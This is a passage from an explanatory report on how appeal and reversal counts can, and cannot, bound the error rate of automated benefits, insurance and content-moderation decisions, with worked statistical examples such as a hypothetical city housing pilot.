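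Initial decisions may have improved, since DWP had also given the staff who made them more time to contact people. That would have left reviewers fewer easy corrections. Or reviewers may have become stricter. Tribunal results provide evidence for both explanations. Tribunals overturned 67% of the decisions they heard for claims decided up to mid-2021 and 65% for claims decided since, which doesn't look like a big improvement. But they overturned 6% of all initial decisions made in 2018–19 and only 2% of those made in 2024–25, although the 2% will rise as more appeals finish.

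DWP's figures don't show whether its system improved when its reversal share fell from 43% to 11%, even though they are far more detailed than a small pilot's would be. An operator that saw such a fall would be very tempted to announce an improvement.

### Why tribunals disagreed with the department

DWP also records one reason for each decision that a tribunal overturns. In *Personal Independence Payment*, the minister Davies (2024) gave Parliament the yearly totals, which come from unpublished data. The table shows selected years.

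| Year | New documents | Oral evidence | Different conclusion on substantially the same facts | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2,000 (9%) | 14,700 (67%) | 2,900 (13%) | 2,300 (10%) |
| 2019 | 2,600 (4%) | 26,200 (43%) | 24,600 (41%) | 7,100 (12%) |
| 2020 | 1,900 (4%) | 11,800 (26%) | 26,100 (58%) | 5,000 (11%) |
| 2022 | 200 (1%) | 8,800 (32%) | 16,700 (61%) | 1,900 (7%) |
| 2023, to September | 300 (1%) | 11,800 (37%) | 17,500 (56%) | 2,000 (6%) |

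The welfare rights site rightsnet (2022) reported an earlier version of these figures, in which tribunals reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts in almost 60% of successful appeals. It noted that this share had grown considerably since the department changed its practice in 2019.

Between 2019 and 2020 the number of these disagreements rose only from 24,600 to 26,100. Their share jumped mainly because reversals based on oral evidence fell by more than half. We would expect that fall if DWP's staff were now collecting evidence that claimants used to give first to the tribunal, but we would also expect it from the pandemic, when telephone, video and paper hearings replaced hearings in person. The number of disagreements did grow substantially earlier, from 2,900 in 2015 to 24,600 in 2019, but most of that growth came before the new practice.

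A different conclusion on the same facts doesn't establish who was right. PIP's points system can turn a small difference of judgment into a reversal. If a case manager gives a claimant six points because she can usually cook a meal, and the tribunal gives her eight because she often can't, the claimant goes from no payment to the standard payment. If an operator has named the tribunal's view as its standard, the case manager's decision is an error by definition. Otherwise, the reversal is evidence that the rules allow two answers. An operator would want to know that before automating the rules, but more accurate software wouldn't fix the problem.

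### Internal and external reviewers

The reversal rate in the PIP figures also depends on who does the reviewing. Of every 1,000 initial decisions that followed an assessment between 2021 and 2025, claimants contested about 200, and DWP's own reviewers changed about 30. About 70 cases then went to appeal. DWP conceded about 13 of these before the hearing, and tribunals overturned about 30 more. The overall reversal rate is therefore about 3% if we count only the internal review and about 7% if we include appeals. Because the city's error budget is 3%, including appeals could decide whether the system expands.

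DWP's internal reviewers had upheld, or not changed enough, every decision that tribunals later overturned, so a decision upheld on internal review can still be wrong. The 65% tribunal success rate doesn't mean the reviewers were wrong in 65% of the cases they upheld, because only about a third of people went on to appeal, and those people may have had the best cases.

Internal reviewers aren't always stricter than external ones. Welsh and Tomlinson's *Administrative Review and the EU Settlement Scheme* found that government reviewers overturned 89.5% of the decisions they re-examined about whether EU citizens could stay in the UK after Brexit. But elsewhere in the immigration system, where a 2014 law had replaced many tribunal appeals with internal review, the lawyer Colin Yeo saw "a much lower success rate for applicants", the immigration law site EIN reported. An official evaluation, *Review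 of appeals process changes in the Immigration Act 2014*, found that limited data made it hard to assess decision quality directly. The lower success rate could therefore mean that the new reviewers were too strict or that the tribunals had been too lenient.

In the EU, users can now take disputes over online platforms' decisions to certified out-of-court bodies, whose rulings are not binding. The 52% reversal share mentioned earlier comes from these bodies, which reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission. Users chose which disputes to bring, so we can infer little from this share about other moderation decisions.

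Even among the cases that people did bring, a reversal may not mean that anyone judged the decision to be wrong. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions by one of the bodies:

- In 7,378 cases (72%), the platform did not send the disputed content, so the centre ruled for the user by default.
- In 1,714 cases (17%), the centre reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision.
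- In 1,193 cases (12%), it reviewed the content and upheld the decision.

The reversal share is 88% with the defaults and 59% without them. About 98% of disputes over suspended accounts appear to have ended in the user's favour, almost all by default, but when the centre could see the content, it overturned only 35% of suspensions. The 35% is based on fewer than 150 cases, and platforms may have sent the content mainly when they expected to win. A gate that counted the defaults would measure how reliably the platform responds to disputes.

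Defaults occur at more than one body. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a Berlin body where Eder and Russo work, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those it reviewed on substance. Platforms reversed their own decisions early in the procedure in 35.8% of completed cases. One platform did so in more than half of its cases and another in about 2%. This difference probably has more to do with company policy than with accuracy.

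Winning such a dispute doesn't always get the content or account back. TikTok handled content in line with User Rights' conclusions in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in only about 13%. An operator that wants to measure corrected decisions shouldn't count a ruling as a reversal if the platform ignored it.

### Reviewers who share the system's blind spots

An independent, careful and generous reviewer can still miss a mistake if she relies on the same information as the software. Suppose 20 people object after the city wrongly stops their housing payments, and caseworkers correct 90% of the mistakes they can see. If they can see all 20, they will restore 18 payments. But if half of the mistakes come from false figures in the tax records, and the caseworkers check the same records, they will see only 10 mistakes and restore nine payments.

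A second caseworker who checked a decision against the same flawed records would make the same mistake as the first, so a city could mistake near-perfect agreement between its reviewers for evidence that the review was reliable. Michigan's fraud findings had this weakness. Anyone who checked a claim against the agency's averaged quarterly wages would have found the same apparent fraud that the computer flagged.

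External reviewers can also judge decisions by the same rules as the system. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. It can catch a moderator who misapplies a nudity rule, but it will mostly uphold decisions that correctly apply a bad rule.

Seeing the software's answer first may also influence the reviewer. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight. It concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that such policies can create a false sense of security. Michigan's investigators were also a weak safeguard. The state reversed 44% of their unappealed fraud findings, although the computer may have sent them the harder cases.

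Green was writing about people who oversee an algorithm as it makes predictions. Someone who reviews a contested decision has an important advantage, because the person affected has often pointed to the mistake. The cleaner's caseworker didn't have to notice unprompted that a bonus looked like monthly pay. But if the objection just says "this is wrong, please look again", as many presumably do, the caseworker has to find any mistake unaided, like the people Green describes. The research he reviewed also predates today's language models, which can write a fluent justification for each decision. That could make reviewers more deferential or give them more claims to check.

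The city could test for deference in its pilot by giving each contested file to two caseworkers, one who sees the software's decision and estimated probability and one who sees only the facts. It would also have to mix in files from people whose payments continued, because otherwise the second caseworker would know the software had stopped every payment in the pile. If the caseworkers who saw the decision restored 10 of the 40 payments and the others restored 18, deference would be a plausible explanation. A gap of two or three payments could easily be chance.

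### When appeals add errors

Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. An essay in Psyche argues that individual appeals could therefore increase the number of errors. It gives the example of wealthy parents who persuade fallible human reviewers to raise their children's exam grades when the low grades were correct. The essay also cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which suggests that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes.

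Whether this happens depends on how many of the contested decisions were wrong to begin with. Let *w* be that share, *s* the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and *f* the chance that she overturns a correct one. Appeals add errors when

(1 − *w*) × *f* > *w* × *s*

Suppose caseworkers correct three quarters of wrong decisions and overturn one in nine correct ones. If 4 of the city's 40 contested stops were wrong, they would correct 3 and wrongly overturn 4 of the other 36, leaving the city with one more error. If 20 of the 40 were wrong, the same caseworkers would correct 15 and wrongly overturn about 2, so errors would fall by about 13. Appeals add errors only if more than half of all reversals are mistakes.

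The argument therefore depends on there being many weak cases, and DWP's 2021 figures offer some support for this. People the department refused outright were much more likely to ask for a reconsideration than people who received some award (47% against 11%), but less likely to win (17% against 29%). Someone who has received nothing has more to gain, so it makes sense for her to try even with a weaker case.

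There is less evidence that the people who contest decisions are mostly advantaged. DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) reports interviews with 37 claimants, both those who had asked for a reconsideration and those who hadn't. Many asked because they were frustrated and felt the assessment had dismissed their experience, and some wanted to complain rather than change the result. Others didn't ask because they were exhausted, expected to lose, or didn't recall reading that they could object. Friends, charities and a Facebook group helped people through the process. These factors could plausibly lead people with weak cases to contest and people with strong cases not to, but they aren't closely related to wealth. The researchers also didn't follow up to see who won.

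Medicare Advantage comes closest to a test. The rough comparison for 2019 implies that about half of the reversals overturned a correct denial, which is the point where appeals would start to add errors, but those reversals were not necessarily wrong. If the reviewer saw paperwork that the insurer had not seen, the denial and the reversal could both be correct on the evidence available at the time. To find wrongful reversals, an auditor would have to judge each reversal on the evidence the reviewer had, and judge the original denial separately on the evidence the insurer had.

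## What reversal counts can prove about the error rate

At the end of a pilot, the operator knows how many decisions it made, how many people contested them and how many of those people won. To decide whether to expand, it needs to know how many of the decisions were wrong.

### Two equations and five unknowns

Let *e* be the error rate. Someone who receives a wrong decision contests it with probability *c*₁, and that contest succeeds with probability *s*₁. Someone who receives a correct decision contests it with probability *c*₀ and wins with probability *s*₀. Adding the two kinds of reversal gives the overall reversal rate *r*:

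*r* = *e* · *c*₁ · *s*₁ + (1 − *e*) · *c*₀ · *s*₀

The operator knows *r* and the contest rate, which equals *e* · *c*₁ + (1 − *e*) · *c*₀. This gives two equations in five unknowns, so many different error rates fit the same record.

Take two systems that each make 10,000 decisions. In both, 1% of people with a correct decision contest it, and reviewers overturn 80% of the contested decisions that are wrong and 5% of those that are correct. System A is wrong 5% of the time, but only 10% of the people affected contest the decision, perhaps because its letters are vague. System B is wrong 1% of the time, and half of the people affected contest the decision.

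| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions contested | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 40 | 40 |
| Correct decisions contested | 95 | 99 |
| Correct decisions overturned | about 5 | about 5 |
| **Total contests** | **145** | **149** |
| **Total reversals** | **about 45** | **about 45** |
| Wrong decisions left in place | 460 | 60 |

The operators see only the two rows in bold, which are almost identical, but System A makes five times as many mistakes and leaves nearly eight times as many uncorrected. A pilot a thousand times larger would measure the same rates more precisely but wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. With these reviewers, any combination in which *e* × *c*₁ is about 0.5% gives nearly the same reversal rate. The error rate could be 0.5% if everyone wronged by the system objected, or 25% if one in fifty did.

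### Solving for the error rate

An operator that somehow knew the other four quantities could rearrange the equation:

*e* = (*r* − *c*₀*s*₀) / (*c*₁*s*₁ − *c*₀*s*₀)

Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, when a medical test misses some infections and gives some false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for cases where one AI model grades another's work and sometimes makes mistakes. In System A, a wrong decision has an 8% chance of ending in a reversal (10% × 80%), and the formula gives the correct 5%. In System B, the chance is 40%, and the formula gives 1%.

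To learn that the chance is 8% rather than 40%, though, the operator needs a set of decisions it knows to be right or wrong. Suppose it audits 1,000 of System A's decisions at random and finds 50 wrong, four of which reviewers had already reversed. Four out of 50 is 8%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%. Putting those limits into the formula gives an error rate between 2% and 13%. The audit alone gives a more precise estimate, since 50 wrong decisions in 1,000 is an error rate of 5%, with an interval of about 4% to 6.5%.

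The formula gives unreliable estimates here because its denominator is small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the signal barely separates right from wrong cases. If people were so unlikely to notice mistakes that *c*₁*s*₁ was less than *c*₀*s*₀, the reversal rate would fall as the system made more errors.

An old audit's 8% applies to a new version of an operator's software only if people contest and reviewers decide exactly as before. Reusing the figure to save money is therefore risky, since the share of contested disability awards that UK officials changed rose from 23% to 39% within a year.

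### A minimum that doesn't depend on who contests

Agarwal and colleagues avoid these unknowns by asking for less. Let *D* be the number of automated decisions in a group, *R* the number reversed and *F* the number that were wrong. If every reversal corrects a different mistake in the group, the reversed decisions are a subset of the wrong ones, so

*R* ≤ *F*

The proof doesn't depend on how people decided whether to contest. Even if everyone who contested was rich or unusually stubborn, there would still be at least *R* mistakes. For Systems A and B, the 40 genuine reversals prove an error rate of at least 0.4%, which is less than a tenth of System A's real rate.

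All three authors work at Meta, which runs the kind of content moderation they discuss, and they haven't tested the method on actual records.

The minimum also holds at any date, because later reversals can only add to the count. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and has an error budget of 3%, or 30,000 wrongful removals. If it eventually reverses 47,000 removals, it will exceed the budget when about 64% of those reversals have arrived. A worse system that eventually reverses 150,000 will exceed it at 20%. Unlike with an ordinary significance test, checking every day doesn't increase the risk of a false alarm.

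An operator that checks the reversal rate partway through a pilot still has to divide by the number of cases in the full pilot. If the full pilot covers 200 housing payments that the software stopped, and caseworkers have restored three of the first 50, that is 6% of the 50 but only 1.5% of the 200, so the pilot has not exceeded a 3% limit for the 200.

The same counting works for some violating posts that were wrongly left up. Suppose the platform also left up 140,000 posts that it removed only after users reported them. Even if all of its million removals were correct, it caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations on its own, or 87.7%, so it missed a 95% target. The million has to include every violating post that any of the platform's systems removed, because leaving some out would make the platform look worse than it is.

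### What has to be true of each reversal

The argument about reversals rests on five conditions. Each of them could fail in the housing pilot.

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Every reversal belongs to a decision in the group | The city counts a payment that it stopped before the pilot began |
| Each reversal belongs to a different decision | The city records one restored payment twice, under two case numbers |
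| The reviewer applies the same rules and standard to the same evidence | The cleaner sends payslips that the city had never seen |
| The reversal identifies a real mistake | A caseworker misreads a file and restores a payment to someone who is ineligible |
| The city fixed the budget in advance, for this group | The city chooses a budget of 6% after seeing that 5% of stops were reversed |

Agarwal and colleagues think the most likely reason for an apparent breach is a mismatch between the two groups. For example, a platform's list of restored posts might include some it restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier, as well as those it restored on appeal. Reversals also have to be matched to the period of the original decision. Anthropic's 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026 may include reversals of earlier bans, so they don't strictly give a minimum number of errors among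 the bans it made in those months.

The condition about evidence is the hardest for a benefits office to meet, because the mistake in a benefits case is often that something is missing from the file. The condition excludes the cleaner's case, which is the clearest mistake in the pilot. It suits content moderation, where the main evidence is usually the post itself, which both the software and the reviewer can see.

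The city could instead define a decision as wrong if it conflicts with the facts on the day it was made. Payslips showing that the cleaner's income was always low enough would prove an error, but payslips showing that she lost hours the following week would not. Her reversal would count towards the minimum, as long as the city used the same definition for its 3% budget.

Some conditions can fail without making the minimum false. For example, if caseworkers wrongly reject valid objections, *R* gets smaller and the minimum becomes less useful. Only reversals that don't correct a mistake can make it false.

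### How many reversals can be wrongful

Let ε be the share of reversals that don't count as corrected mistakes under these conditions, such as those based on new evidence. The minimum becomes

*F* ≥ (1 − ε) × *R*

and the operator has exceeded its budget *b* if (1 − ε) × *R*/*D* is greater than *b*. In the example of 47,000 reversals per million removals, this holds unless ε reaches

1 − 30,000/47,000 = 36.2%

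So the conclusion would fail only if the platform were wrong about more than a third of the appeals it granted. In the housing pilot, caseworkers restored 10 payments and the 3% budget allows six mistakes, so the break-even point is 40%. The finding holds if three of the 10 reversals were wrongful, but not if four were.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing the break-even point. They expect it to be high enough in most cases that the platform can act without measuring ε. A platform that wants to measure ε can have reviewers re-examine a sample of successful appeals under the original standard, without telling them the earlier outcome. Agarwal and colleagues caution that a figure averaged over several policy areas doesn't apply to each area separately.

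A margin of 36.2% is probably not comfortable for benefits and insurance. When tribunals overturned UK disability decisions in 2023, only 56% of the reversals came from a different conclusion on substantially the same facts. In Medicare Advantage, perhaps half of the 2019 reversals corrected a denial that was wrong when the insurer made it. If either share applied to the 47,000 reversals, fewer than 30,000 would be left, and the platform would not have exceeded its budget. Neither figure comes from content moderation, where new evidence should matter less. But the operator of a benefits pilot would be unwise to rely on the margin when its caseworkers could record the reason for each reversal.

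The share of wrongful reversals also tends to rise as a system improves. In Systems A and B, about 5 of the 45 reversals are wrongful, or 11%. If System A's error rate fell to 0.1% and nothing else changed, 10 of 10,000 decisions would be wrong. On average, fewer than one of those would be reversed, but there would still be about five wrongful reversals, so more than 80% of reversals would be wrongful. This can't falsely trigger a 3% stop rule, because wrongful reversals amount to only 0.05% of decisions, but it could falsely trigger a very strict one.

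A proven breach also concerns only the decisions already made. Ten genuine reversals among the pilot's 200 stops don't prove that the software would be wrong more than 3% of the time in the long run, which is what the city needs to know before expanding. Software with a true long-run error rate of exactly 3% would make 10 or more mistakes in 200 stops about 8% of the time. Drawing conclusions about future decisions therefore requires ordinary statistics, with enough cases and a correction for repeated checks. This weakness is tolerable in a stop rule, because a city that has wrongly stopped 10 people's rent money has good reason to pause and investigate anyway.

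### Why a low count proves nothing

In the housing pilot, caseworkers reversed 10 stops and upheld 30, and nobody contested the other 160. Even if all 40 of those decisions were right, anywhere from 10 to 170 of the 200 stops could have been wrong, which is an error rate of 5% to 85%. Fewer objections, stricter caseworkers or an earlier cut-off date would lower the bottom of that range without improving the software.

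According to the figures in O'Rourke's report, US audits of unemployment claims found that 35% of Georgia's 2023 denials for insufficient earnings were improper, and the state had resolved none of the improper denials in the auditors' sample of 146 before the audits finished. A gate that counted corrections up to that point would have recorded zero. In 73% of the improper denials, the state's normal procedures could not have detected the mistake, so a reviewer who followed them carefully would have upheld the denial.

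A count can also be zero because complaints never reach the system that counts them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, an AI judge noted suspected bugs in 125. But the gate reacted only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so the notes had no effect on it. A city could likewise miss complaints made by phone if it counts only completed appeal forms. Zhang and colleagues add that the Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help when the observed rate is zero, because there is no signal to correct.

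### When to call a result uninformative

Agarwal and colleagues want every check to end in one of three results: a finding, no finding, or uninformative. A finding means the genuine reversals exceeded the budget. No finding means they didn't, which is not evidence that the system is good. A result is uninformative if the check could never have produced a finding, however bad the system was.

They give an exact criterion for the last of these. Let *D*ₐ be the number of decisions that people are allowed to appeal. Since reviewers can't reverse more than that, the check can never produce a finding if

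(1 − ε) × *D*ₐ/*D* ≤ *b*

The English planning rule's 10% threshold fails this test for an authority that refuses only one application in ten. The test also discourages lax targets, because allowing more errors makes more results uninformative.

The criterion is too easy to pass, however, because it depends on how many people could appeal rather than how many do. Anthropic lets banned users appeal, so its bans would pass at almost any error budget. But users appealed only 3.5% of bans in the first half of 2026. With a budget of 5%, Anthropic could have granted every appeal without exceeding it. With a budget of 1%, users would have had to win 29% of their appeals for reversals to exceed it, and they won under 11%.

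Agarwal and colleagues let operators set a stricter threshold if they declare it before extracting the data. The city could declare that a result is uninformative unless the contest rate is at least three times the error budget, or 9%. The original pilot, with a contest rate of 20%, would meet this threshold. The version with a longer appeal form had a contest rate of 6% and a reversal rate of exactly 3%, so it would be uninformative instead of narrowly passing. The factor of three is arbitrary, but any such threshold would stop the city from mistaking a broken appeals process for one that few people needed to use.

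### What a random audit adds

If the reversals don't exceed the budget, the city needs a sample that includes uncontested decisions to learn whether the rest are sound. It already knows from appeals that 10 of the 200 stops were wrong, so it can draw its random sample from the other 190. If auditors examine 40 of these and find four wrong, the city can estimate that about 19 of the 190 were wrong and add the 10 known errors. The total of 29 is close to the true 30, though an estimate from 40 cases could easily be much further off. Financial auditors combine known and projected errors in the same way.

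The US unemployment audits show how misleading corrections can be without a random sample. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

| Reason for denial, 2023 | Improper denials | Share of these already resolved | Resolved improper denials per 1,000 denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little past earnings | 11.3% | 13.1% | 15 |
| Reason the job ended | 11.1% | 2.2% | 2 |
| Continuing requirements | 12.9% | 10.5% | 14 |

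The error rates for deciding why jobs ended and for assessing past earnings are almost the same. Someone who saw only the last column would think that states were six or seven times more accurate at deciding why jobs ended. These two kinds of decision are a real example of Systems A and B, although the resolved cases include some that states corrected without an appeal and exclude appeals that succeeded after the audit finished.

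The audit also shows why so few improper denials over job endings were fixed. In half of them, the state had identified the issue and then taken the wrong action, a kind of detail that appeals records don't contain.

Even when an audit samples decisions at random, its accuracy depends on the standard the auditors apply. For nearly 15 years, staff attorneys at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals reviewed a random 5–10% of draft decisions to measure accuracy and reduce reversals by higher courts. Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and colleagues (2019) studied almost 600,000 of the Board's cases in *Quality review of mass adjudication*. According to a summary by Agarwal and colleagues, they found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often courts sent cases back. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that the Board was still advertising an accuracy rate of 94%, which Ames and colleagues judged inaccurate.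 Ames described the attorneys as "producing an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

Auditors' false alarms distort the measured error rate most when errors are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows this for AI models that label posts, and the arithmetic is the same for human auditors. If auditors wrongly fault 1% of correct decisions and the software is wrong 0.1% of the time, the measured error rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. At the housing pilot's error rate of 15%, the same false alarms would add less than one percentage point.

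### Why not compare reversals with the audit?

An operator with both an audit and an appeals record can check one against the other, but this doesn't measure the quality of decisions. Agarwal and colleagues realised this only after they had built the check. It would flag a problem if, for example, an audit implied that at most 20 of the 200 stops were wrong and caseworkers had reversed 25.

Genuine reversals can never outnumber mistakes. If there are 25 genuine reversals and the audit's upper limit on mistakes is 20, the true number of mistakes must also exceed 20, so the limit was too low. But auditors choose the limit so that this rarely happens, perhaps 2.5% of the time at most. If the software gets much worse, a sound audit will find more mistakes and its upper limit will rise. Reversals will still rarely exceed the limit, so a failing system can pass this check indefinitely, as an excellent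 one can.

When the alarm goes off, either the audit sample was unrepresentative by chance or one of the audit's assumptions failed. The auditors might have sampled different decisions from those in the appeals database, or many of the reversals might have been wrongful. The comparison is a useful test of the measurement because it can reveal these problems, but it can also mislead an operator that runs it many times. If the chance of a false alarm were 2.5% in each of 20 independent policy areas, the chance of at least one would be about 40%.

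The city should test the system by comparing the audit directly with its 3% budget. If the audit's lower limit is above 3%, that is good evidence for stopping. If the upper limit is below 3%, the city has evidence for expanding that no number of reversals could provide. The budget must not come from the appeals record, because a platform that defines accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned would be testing the record against itself.

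### Why capture-recapture fails

Ecologists have a clever way to count animals they can't see. They catch and mark 100 fish, release them, and later catch 50 more. If 10 of the 50 have marks, the first catch was about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500 fish. An operator might hope to count its mistakes like this, with appeals as the first catch and an audit as the second. If the two lists contain *N*₁ and *N*₂ mistakes and share *N*₁₂ of them, the estimated total is

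*N* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a slightly adjusted version of this formula to estimate missed infections and states the formula's requirements. The population must be closed, cases must be matchable between the lists, the lists must be independent, and every case must be equally likely to appear on a given list. Without such assumptions, according to *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021), the lists are "completely uninformative" about the share of cases they have captured.

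Mistakes in decisions break the last two requirements, because an obvious mistake is more likely both to provoke an appeal and to be recognised by an auditor. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) describes the same problem with severe cases of a disease, which tend to appear in both samples. This makes the overlap too large, so the estimate is too small.

Suppose 100 of System A's 500 mistakes are obvious and 400 are subtle. Appeals correct 32 obvious mistakes and 8 subtle ones. Auditors re-examine all 10,000 decisions and recognise 90 obvious mistakes and 80 subtle ones. About 30 mistakes will be on both lists, so the formula gives 40 × 170 / 30, or about 227, less than half the true number. If the auditors examined only a tenth of the decisions, they would find about 17 mistakes, three of them also on the appeals list. The estimate would still be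 about 227, but one more shared mistake would lower it to 170 and one fewer would raise it to 340. Agarwal and colleagues call such estimates too unstable to be useful.

That may be slightly too harsh. In the full audit, the estimate of 227 is closer to the truth than the 170 mistakes that the auditors found. This kind of dependence pushes the estimate down, so an operator with very large lists could treat it as a rough minimum, though wrongful reversals would push it back up and it couldn't justify expansion. If auditors recognised every mistake in a random sample, the lists would be independent and the formula would work, but the operator could then scale up the audit and ignore the appeals list. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three lists, so that researchers can assess the dependence between them. A third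 list of mistakes, perhaps from a charity that helps claimants, would probably contain the same obvious ones.

### The selective labels problem

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) gave computer scientists their name for a more general form of this difficulty, and illustrates it with bail. A judge has to release a defendant before the court can learn whether he would fail to appear, so the known outcomes come from an unrepresentative group that the judge chose.

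D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem when he advised a company that made small loans. He could easily test an AI system on people who had received loans, because the company knew who had repaid. But if the AI would have lent to someone the loan officers had refused, there was no repayment to check. D'Amour calls these cases the ambiguous set. These applicants might all have repaid or all defaulted, so the larger the set, the wider the range of possible error rates. The 160 uncontested stops in the housing pilot are such a set, which is why its error rate could be anywhere between 5% and 85%. The pilot's problem is worse in one respect, because a reversal is only a caseworker's opinion, whereas the company knew for a fact whether a loan had been repaid.

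*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) replaces the range with a single figure under two assumptions. In the pilot, the first would mean that among people with the same recorded facts, contested and uncontested decisions are wrong equally often. The second would mean that people of every recorded type have some chance of contesting. The city could then adjust for differences in who contests, such as younger recipients contesting more often.

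Contests violate the first assumption almost by design. The cleaner objects because she knows her income figure is false, while another woman with an identical file doesn't object because hers is true. Adjusting for age or recorded income wouldn't help, since both are the same in the two files. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden differences makes evaluations misleading. A random audit satisfies both assumptions because the city picks the cases by lottery, so what people know about their own income doesn't affect which cases are picked.

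A randomised trial can answer the narrower question of whether the software makes more mistakes than caseworkers. D'Amour reviews work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who show that if people are randomly assigned to human decision makers with or without AI help, researchers can measure the difference in decision quality even though many outcomes are missing. The city could likewise assign recipients at random to its software or to caseworkers and compare the reversal rates. If people contested equally readily in both groups, and reviewers treated their objections alike, the group with more reversals would probably have more mistakes. The letters would have to be equally informative and conceal whether software or a caseworker had decided, since people who trust computers might not contest a computer's decision. Even then, both error rates could be well over the 3% budget.

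## How many decisions and how much time a pilot needs

A low reversal count can't show on its own that a system is safe. But if an operator is willing to assume how often a mistake ends in a reversal, a low count puts an upper limit on the error rate. The limit gets tighter as the pilot includes more decisions and gives people more time to contest them, though the pilot usually has to be much larger and longer than an operator would like.

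### No reversals in 2,000 decisions

If each decision independently has a chance *p* of ending in a reversal, the chance of seeing no reversals in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An operator that sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make this result less than 5% likely. The largest value it can't rule out is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This approximation is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it, when *n* is above 30, to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and starts putting low-risk patients in ordinary beds. After six months, none of the 100 patients placed in ordinary beds has been harmed. By the rule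 of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

A city learns of a wrong decision only if someone contests it and a reviewer agrees, whereas the hospital would notice a cardiac arrest. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A reversal count is usually not a very thorough search for wrong decisions.

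In System A, the earlier example with vague letters, a wrong decision had an 8% chance of being reversed. If a pilot with the same chance makes 2,000 decisions and has no reversals, the reversal rate is at most 3/2,000, or 0.15% per decision. Dividing this by 8% gives an upper limit of about 1.9% on the error rate. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the pilot would need 3,750 decisions without a reversal. Auditors who recognised every mistake could show the same by checking 300 random decisions and finding no errors.

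| Chance that a mistake comes to light | Clean decisions needed to show an error rate below 3% | Clean decisions needed to show an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (perfect audit) | 100 | 300 |
| 33% (housing pilot) | 300 | 900 |
| 8% (System A) | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 3% | 3,333 | 10,000 |

The 8% is an assumption. An audit of 1,000 of System A's decisions could only place it between about 3% and 19%. The upper limit from the same 2,000 decisions would be 5% if the true figure were 3%, and 0.8% if it were 19%. A larger pilot would lower both limits, but the higher one would still be about six times the lower.

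The operator should also count only decisions that someone had a reason to contest, which in the housing pilot means the 200 stopped payments. Even if the city had known in advance that caseworkers would correct a third of the mistakes, it could have concluded from zero reversals in 200 stops only that the error rate was at most 4.5%, which is above its 3% budget. No result from this pilot could therefore have justified expansion on reversals alone. The city would have needed at least 300 stops, which would have required about 3,000 recipients. If caseworkers had corrected only 8% of the mistakes, as with System A, it would have needed 12,500 recipients.

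Very small pilots can rule out very common harms. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, discuss the cancer drug cisplatin, which permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients took a protective treatment and none lost hearing, researchers could be 90% confident that the treatment had brought the rate below 31%. That result would be a good reason to run a larger trial, though Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless. A city that extends its software to everyone after a pilot needs stronger evidence, because it has no larger trial planned.

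### Giving good systems a fair chance

A rule that required no reversals at all would hold back most good systems. If System A's error rate fell to 0.5%, half of the 1% limit, it would have only a 22% chance of making 3,750 decisions without a genuine reversal. Reviewers in that example also wrongly overturn about 5 of every 10,000 correct decisions, so even flawless software would have only a 15% chance of making 3,750 decisions without a reversal.

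Manufacturers have a similar problem when they inspect a sample of parts to decide whether to accept a delivery. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, they typically tolerate a 5% risk of rejecting a good delivery and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one. For a delivery of 1,000 parts, an inspector could test 134 and accept the delivery if at most three are defective. The inspector would then accept 97% of deliveries in which 1% of the parts are defective, but only 8% of those in which 5% are. The inspector could instead test 88 parts, accept the delivery if at most one is defective, reject it if at least four are, and test another 88 if two or three are. The risks are about the same, but the inspector tests fewer parts on average.

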